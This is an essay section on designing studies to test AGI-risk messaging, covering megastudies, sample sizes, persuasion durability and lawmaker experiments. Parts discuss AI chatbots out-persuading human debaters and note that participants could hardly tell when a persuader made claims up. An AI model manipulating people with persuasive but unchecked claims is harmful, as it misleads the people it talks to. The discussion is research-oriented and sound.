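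Nanotechnology is a useful case because few people remember it. Around 2000, some writers warned that tiny self-copying machines might consume the living world, a scenario they called "grey goo". The Canadian campaign group ETC called for a moratorium on nanomaterials, and Prince Charles expressed concern. Despite the apocalyptic warnings and a celebrity's involvement, no government stopped the research, and American surveys in the following years found that most people had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. Scientists also came to regard grey goo as very unlikely, so the lack of a panic may have been fortunate.

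A fairer estimate requires researchers to choose their cases before looking at the outcome. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page did so in a 2014 study of 1,779 policy questions that pollsters asked Americans between 1981 and 2002. They checked whether the government made each proposed change within four years. Even when about 80% of the public favoured a change, it happened only about 43% of the time.

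Gilens and Page also accounted for what wealthy people and interest groups wanted, and concluded that average citizens had almost no independent influence. Critics, including the political scientist Peter Enns, replied that average and wealthy Americans agree on most questions, so the data can hardly separate their influence. That dispute doesn't affect the 43% figure, but the figure doesn't measure the public's influence, because some of those changes would have happened anyway.

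That comparison is still sobering for AI safety standards, which 86% of Americans told Quinnipiac they wanted. Standards could become more likely if people saw the issue as important. In a 2003 review of studies on opinion and policy, the sociologist Paul Burstein found that governments respond more to the public on issues that people consider important. But few of the questions that Gilens and Page studied concerned an industry that governments also see as vital to national security. Lawmakers who fear losing a race with China may resist even a large and determined majority.

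## Larger study designs that could settle what small studies cannot

Researchers can vary messages, speakers and advertisements in experiments, but they cannot rerun a historical campaign without its film or march. Experiments on climate change, prejudice and elections have varied these elements on a scale that nobody seems to have tried for AGI risk. The closest are Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, which had 10,800 participants but compared only three sets of headlines and did not follow up with them.

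### Many messages, one sample

Seismic's ranking put jobs first, and Social Change Lab's trial put environmental damage first. The studies used different texts and questions in different countries, so it is hard to say why their results differ. A megastudy avoids this problem by testing many messages on the same population, with the same questions and a shared control group.

For example, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 interventions that behavioural scientists had proposed. The study included 59,440 people in 63 countries, and its control group read a passage from a novel. The researchers asked participants about their beliefs and their views on policies. They also offered them a tedious task, checking pages of numbers, and funded a real tree for each page finished.

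| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0–100) | Making it feel closer in time and place | +2.3 points |
| Support for climate policies (0–100) | Writing a letter to someone in a future generation | +2.6 points |
| Willingness to share information | Provoking negative emotions | +12.1% |
| Trees planted | None | No increase |

The emotional intervention increased sharing the most, but it reduced support for climate policy among people whose initial belief in climate change was low to moderate. If a frightening film about AGI had the same effects, its makers would see it spread quickly and might never learn that it was reducing doubters' support for the policy the film was meant to promote.

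The interventions that took longest also reduced tree planting, perhaps because participants ran out of patience. After Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each intervention took, five others appeared to increase planting. An AGI megastudy should therefore use messages of similar length.

Later megastudies also found that attitudes are easier to change than behaviour. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, tested ten well-known messages on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none increased donations. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, had more success changing behaviour. They tested 17 interventions on 31,324 Americans. Their outcomes included letters that they delivered to participants'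 representatives. The most consistently effective intervention described climate campaigns that had worked and told people that taking part would make them happier. It raised advocacy by up to 10 points.

These tournaments can also show that popular methods fail. In Sinclair and colleagues' tournament, a carbon footprint calculator, a tool that environmental agencies widely promote, did not motivate people to change their behaviour.

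An AGI version could settle much of the argument about themes. Organisers would invite texts from MIRI, Seismic and Social Change Lab, and from critics who think extinction warnings backfire. They would need at least two texts on each theme, because a single badly written text could make its theme look ineffective. They would also need an irrelevant decoy, such as AI Impacts' paragraph on music. After reading, participants would choose between policies and could write a real letter.

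Experiments on related questions have begun. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a trial registered in June 2026, randomises people to different videos and measures support for AI regulation, but it is about jobs and wealth. *Data for* (Zhang, 2026), a study of who defines AI's risks, describes an experiment on 635 Chinese adults that varied whether a message came from scientists, governments, AI companies or other sources. With about 106 people per source, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.39 SD or more.

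### How many people a study needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance threshold, a study comparing two equal groups needs about 15.7/d² people in each group, where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations.

| Effect to detect | People in each group | Total for ten messages and a control group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 SD | 390 | 4,300 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 | 17,300 |
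| 0.05 SD | 6,280 | 69,100 |

Organisers can save money by making the control group larger than the others, because every message is compared with it. With about 3,270 people in the control group and 1,030 reading each message, a ten-message study could detect an effect of 0.1 SD with 13,600 people, instead of the 17,300 needed with equal groups. But it could reliably tell two messages apart only if their effects differed by at least about 0.12 SD.

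Even a megastudy will overestimate the effect of its best-performing message. If all ten messages had the same true effect of 0.05 SD, and 1,570 people read each, chance alone would make the best one's effect look like 0.09 SD on average. The organisers should test the top two or three again on new people before anyone spends a campaign budget on them.

### Whether the effect lasts

In *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), David Broockman and Joshua Kalla show how to test whether persuasion lasts. They invited 68,378 registered voters in Miami to take part in what looked like a general series of opinion surveys. They randomly assigned half of the 1,825 who answered to a visit from canvassers who talked about prejudice against transgender people, and the other half to a visit about recycling. They then sent the 501 people who came to the door further surveys after three days, three weeks,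 six weeks and three months.

Each survey included only a few relevant questions among dozens of others, so participants had little reason to connect it with the visit. The groups being compared were also similar because everyone in both had opened the door to a canvasser. A conversation of about ten minutes made people more accepting of transgender people, and the change lasted at least three months.

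The conversations at first seemed to have no effect on support for a law against discrimination. When the researchers added a definition of "transgender" to the question, a difference appeared, probably because many people in the recycling group had not known the word. A survey that asks about "superintelligence" without defining it could fail to detect an effect for the same reason.

This design loses most of its participants. Only 385 of the original 68,378 people answered the three-month survey. At that rate, a similar trial that could detect 0.1 SD after three months would have to start by writing to about 560,000 voters, or somewhat fewer if it adjusted for people's earlier answers. A trial that size may be necessary, because the first result was unusually large. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports three more field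 experiments, which found the effect of about 0.08 SD that CeSIA's head cites. In one of them, conversations that offered only arguments had no effect, while those in which canvassers and voters also exchanged personal stories did.

Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, assigned members of the public and of policy elites to read one of five opinion pieces. Readers moved towards the writer's position by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the change lasted at least a month. Someone could cheaply repeat this experiment with Yudkowsky's essay in *Time* to learn whether the worry it causes also lasts a month.

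### Advertising randomised by region

People in a survey have to look at the message. Researchers can randomise which regions are shown an advertisement to learn how it affects people who are trying to watch something else.

For *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues persuaded a governor's campaign to let them experiment with about $2 million of television and radio advertising. They randomly chose the start date and frequency of the television advertisements in each Texas media market, and polled voters throughout. According to J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, the governor's standing was 4.73 points higher in weeks with advertisements, but the gain had disappeared a week later.

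A campaign on AGI that polled people while its advertisements were running could therefore report a real effect that would be gone by the time Congress voted. If MIRI randomised which regions saw "Do Not Accept" first, pollsters could ask people in every region what they consider the country's most important problem, during the advertisements and a month afterwards.

Regional trials are noisy, however, because people in one town see the same local news and resemble each other. Suppose pollsters interview 100 people in each of 40 towns, and 2% of the variation in answers comes from differences between towns. The 4,000 interviews are only about as informative as 1,340 interviews with unconnected people. Adding towns improves precision much more than adding interviews in the same towns.

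Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, got a result this noisy even with 1,014 counties in their treatment group. They spent $100,000 showing YouTube users a 27-second video of Donald Trump recommending COVID-19 vaccines. They estimate that the advertisements led to 103 extra vaccinations per county, or about 104,000 in total, at less than a dollar each. But the margin of error was about 155 per county, so the video may have had no effect. An effect on letters to Congress about AI would probably be harder to detect, because few people write them.

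An advertiser can avoid some of the noise by randomising individual viewers instead. In a YouTube trial reported in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, about 967,000 people saw one of two short videos on manipulation, and a random 30% of them got a one-question test within a day. One question could show whether people remembered what the advertisement was meant to teach, but not whether they had become politically active.

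*Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* (2026) reports more durable results than the Texas trial. In 46 of 48 comparisons, people who had seen an advertisement were more likely to give the answer it supported, and the researchers still found a difference on climate change after 229 days. These were quasi-experiments, so the people who saw the advertisements may already have differed from those who did not. They also measured a belief that the advertisement had stated directly, which people may retain longer than a preference for a candidate. Similarly, a viewer might remember for months that scientists have warned of extinction from AGI and still not think about it when voting.

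### When opponents answer back

Six weeks after the visits, Broockman and Kalla also tested whether the effect would survive opposing messages by showing both groups an attack advertisement from a real campaign against transgender rights. Support for the law fell in both groups, but the people who had talked about prejudice remained about 0.4 points more supportive, on a scale from −3 to +3, than those who had talked about recycling. The effect of the conversations was still present at the three-month survey, by which time the advertisement's effect had faded.

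Both groups had to see the attack. If only the persuaded group had seen it, nobody could have separated the effect of the attack from the natural fading of the conversation's influence.

An AGI study could follow the same steps. A random half of participants would read a case for safety testing, and a month later everyone would watch an advertisement of the kind that Leading the Future pays for, saying that regulation will hand the future to China. If the first group still supported testing more than the second, the 86% support for safety standards in Quinnipiac's poll would look less fragile. If support was equal in the two groups, campaigners would do better to save their money for the weeks just before a vote. Engagious played its focus groups an opposing script that it considered weak, so a new study should have opponents write their own.

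### Chatbots and co-written stories

Two newer methods of persuasion could change what outreach can do, and the first is conversation with an AI system. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people compete to change British participants' views on ten policy questions through typed conversations, which usually lasted about 14 minutes.

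The human competitors included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for them. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something else, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters were still less persuasive after eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person.

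The AI also did better at raising money. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI by 21.3 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Detecting the AI's remaining effect takes about 46 times as many people as detecting its original effect. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

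*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with campaign advertising in two experiments with 19,145 participants. One issue was whether illegal immigrants should qualify for lower college fees. A conversation with a chatbot raised support by about 20 percentage points, and a short video raised it by about 14.

Neither team tried the method on AGI risk. It seems well suited to the topic, because people doubt the danger for very different reasons and a leaflet cannot answer them all. A chatbot could give one reply to someone who thinks AI only follows its programming and another to someone who thinks AGI is a century away. Researchers could therefore use a chatbot to find out whether the objections people give to the CAIS statement are their real reasons for disagreeing with it.

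The objection to using a persuasive chatbot in a campaign is partly practical, because AI companies own the systems and, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, can decide which positions their models will argue for. An organisation that warns about manipulative AI would also look hypocritical at best if it used such a chatbot to frighten voters.

The second method is to have people write a story about themselves with an AI's help. In *The As-If Machine*, participants who imagined waiting 14 months for a specialist in this way felt the danger was 0.36 SD closer than people who read a professional story did, but their support for science funding was only 0.16 SD higher. Their support was 0.10 SD higher than that of people who had co-written a story on an unrelated subject, a difference that could be due to chance.

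In a second experiment with 894 people, the main group wrote about an attack on satellites disrupting their own day. The gain in closeness was almost the same, 0.38 SD over a professional story, but support for protecting satellites rose by 0.54 SD. The researchers had expected opinions to shift more on satellites because the subject divides people less. Effects were generally larger among people who knew little about the issue.

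It is unclear whether AGI is more like satellites or science funding, because most people know little about how someone might lose control of an AI system, but many already have opinions about AI. In a trial, researchers could ask people to write about a week in which an AI agent escaped from a company and disrupted their bank or hospital. They would need to ask participants how likely the event is as well as how close it feels, because the story could make people overestimate its probability.

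### Lawmakers

Given these sample sizes, a survey experiment can't be expected to settle how to talk to Congress. Even if every member took part, the smallest effect it could reliably detect would be about 0.24 SD, three times the effect of the doorstep conversations in Kalla and Broockman's later trials. Adding the whole House of Commons and European Parliament would bring the total to 1,905 politicians, and even with full participation the limit would be about 0.13 SD. With only the 129 state legislators who answered Jacobson and colleagues' survey, the limit would be about 0.49 SD.

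Researchers can detect smaller effects by recording each lawmaker's position beforehand. If members' earlier and later positions correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier ones lowers the smallest effect a study of Congress could detect from 0.24 to about 0.17 SD. Researchers could take the earlier positions from past votes and speeches, so lawmakers wouldn't have to fill in a questionnaire.

They can also measure many decisions by each person, as Zelizer did with bills, or study lower levels of government. The United States has more than 7,000 state legislators. An experiment that randomised all their offices and counted public actions, such as sponsoring a bill on AI incident reports, could detect effects of about 0.07 SD. The estimates may still be imprecise, since the main result of the Brazilian trial was uncertain even with 1,818 mayors.

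ControlAI could create a random comparison group without giving up any meetings. It cannot meet everyone in the same month anyway, so it could randomize the order. Because colleagues talk to each other, it would be sensible to randomize whole regional party groups or shared offices instead of individual members.

No study design will show how a briefing affects the three or four people who negotiate a treaty. The best available evidence is a careful record of what they believed and asked for before and after the briefing, written before anyone knows how the negotiations ended.

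### Measuring harm

Almost every study of AGI messages has asked whether people became more worried or more supportive. A study that also looked for harm would need questions like these, chosen before it began:

| Possible harm | What researchers could measure |
|---|---|
| Division by party | The message's effect on Democrats compared with its effect on Republicans |
| Support for ineffective measures | Choices between a popular but empty rule and one that specialists consider useful |
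| Distress | Anxiety, sleep and hopelessness, a week later as well as on the day |
| Loss of trust in the messenger | Willingness to hear from the same organisation again |
| Interest in building AGI | Clicks on jobs at AI developers, or a preference for building it faster |

Testing whether a message affects Democrats and Republicans differently takes far more people than testing whether it works. Detecting an average effect of 0.1 SD takes a total of 3,140 people, but detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between the effects on the two parties takes about 12,560. Small studies that report "no partisan difference" have usually had too few participants to detect one. Voelkel and colleagues had a large sample and found that climate messages worked about equally well across party lines. This is encouraging for AGI, but they did not test the effect of hearing such messages from one party's politicians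 for years.

Pollsters can measure support for ineffective policies only if they offer an alternative. In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, 57% wanted to ban a local data centre that no AI-specific rules covered. Only 38% still wanted the ban when the alternative was a data centre with compulsory safeguards. If a message raised support for the ban in the first question but not in the second, it would have made people angrier without making them want a total ban. Researchers could ask a similar pair of questions about a pause on AGI.

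Serious distress is rare, so averages can hide it. If none of 1,000 participants has a severe reaction, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 people in a campaign that reaches a million. Only a very large trial, or a way for people to report complaints during the campaign, would detect reactions that rare.

Some good questions about trust already exist. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked Americans and Britons whether they would block campaign messages sent using AI, and whether organisations that send them harm their own cause. An AGI group could ask the same about its leaflets. It would have particular reason to ask before adopting chatbots, since the British participants already leaned towards seeing AI as a danger, averaging 5.07 on a seven-point scale of perceived risk.

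Interest in building AGI matters most among people who could do it. If one in 200 computer science students clicked on an advertisement for jobs at an AI developer without reading a warning, and reading one doubled this to one in 100, a trial would need about 4,670 students in each group to detect the change. Such a trial would be expensive but possible through universities, and it would test the claim about DeepMind's and OpenAI's founders on a new generation.

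A study can find "no significant harm" from a message because it had too few participants to detect the harm. If 20% of the public wants to build AGI faster, a study needs about 6,280 people in each group to show that a message raises that share by no more than two percentage points. Before the study starts, the researchers and the campaign should agree on the largest harm they would accept, and the campaign should stop if the study can't rule out a larger harm.

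### Informing and manipulating

A campaign that tests a hundred texts and keeps the most persuasive could end up with a misleading one without anyone intending it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. The organisers should therefore check every text for accuracy before testing, preferably with the help of someone who disagrees with its conclusion.

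Uncertainty is a harder problem. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature* notes that audiences tend to demand exact answers that experts often cannot give. Informed people disagree widely about whether AGI will kill everyone, but an advocate may be tempted to say that it will. Acknowledging the disagreement may hurt advocates' credibility less than they fear. *Preregistration*, the plan for a megastudy of 20 ways to strengthen trust in American climate scientists, cites an experiment in which people credited scientists with more expertise when the scientists presented both sides of an argument. An AGI study could compare a confident warning, the same warning with an honest range of expert estimates, and a version with both that range and the best counterargument.

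Disclosing that AI wrote a message may not make it less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested such labels on 1,601 Americans in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. If the title's conclusion also holds for chatbots, a campaign has no good excuse for hiding that a chatbot wrote its messages. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person, so their results don't show whether it does.

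One way to tell whether a message informs or manipulates people is to look at who changes their mind. Accurate information should make people less sure of their view if they think extinction is impossible, and also if they think it is certain. A message that makes everyone more afraid, including people who were already more afraid than most experts, is doing something other than informing them. AI Impacts may have seen an expert estimate of 5% reassure people who had started at 11%. An advocate who therefore cited the figure only to audiences it alarmed would be manipulating people with a true statement.

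Researchers could also tell participants afterwards how they chose the message and what it left out, then ask whether they still hold their new opinion and whether they feel fairly treated. If many feel tricked, that suggests the message has an ethical problem and would probably work less well once a newspaper described it.

*Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature* warns against blaming people who cannot do what a campaign asks of them. Telling a truck driver that humanity's survival depends on him is unkind if he has no realistic way to help. Researchers running a trial that might frighten people should give them a clear description beforehand, the right to leave and some support afterwards. In trials on lawmakers, who have not agreed to take part, researchers should at least use real organisations and real offers, as Schiff and Schiff did, and not invent constituents.

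People can misuse even honest findings. The UK AI Security Institute does not allow Hackenburg and colleagues to share most of their transcripts, partly because someone could use the scored conversations to train more persuasive systems. An AI company could similarly use a public ranking of arguments about AGI to decide which ones to attack first. The risk is probably modest, because companies can pay for their own tests. Keeping the results secret would also leave everyone else relying on instinct.

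### Who should pay for the research and who should run it

Most of the people who have tested AGI messages want the messages to work. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* came from a campaign foundation, a campaign agency and a think tank. Kestin and Soares tested a talk that Soares himself gave, and Engagious has not named its client. Advocates often know the arguments best and are willing to pay for the tests. But they also choose which questions to ask, can stop testing once they get a result they like, and can leave studies unpublished.

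Replacing them with an AI company would not help, because it would have the opposite bias. The UK AI Security Institute, which supported the debating study and employed several of its authors, is a better candidate, but it belongs to a government that also wants AI investment. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which has long funded work on AI risk, paid for Chen, Kalla and Le's experiments. University researchers ran them and disclosed the grant, which is a reasonable model if the funder has no say over the design or publication.

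The rules of the study matter more than finding a neutral funder. Voelkel and colleagues published their study as a registered report, meaning a journal reviewed the plan and agreed to publish before anyone saw the results. The journal would then publish the results even if messages about extinction or jobs performed poorly. Supporters and critics could also design the study together and record their predictions. Leicht and MIRI, for example, could agree in advance on a result that would count against each of them.

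Other people also need to be able to check the data. In 2015 the journal *Science* retracted a celebrated study by Michael LaCour and Donald Green, which reported that canvassers could change minds about same-sex marriage. According to PBS, LaCour denied wrongdoing but said the original data no longer existed. Broockman and Kalla helped expose the problems while trying to build on the study, then ran their own trial in Miami. For a large AGI study, a separate team could hold the raw data and repeat the analysis before publication. The 63-country climate project had 258 researchers, so collaboration on this scale is possible.

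Cost should not be the main obstacle. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour. At that rate, paying 17,300 people for ten minutes each in a ten-message study would cost about £35,000, not counting staff, follow-up surveys and the recruitment website's fees. Even at ten times that price, the study would cost much less than the $3.2 million that MIRI alone expected to spend on outreach in 2026.
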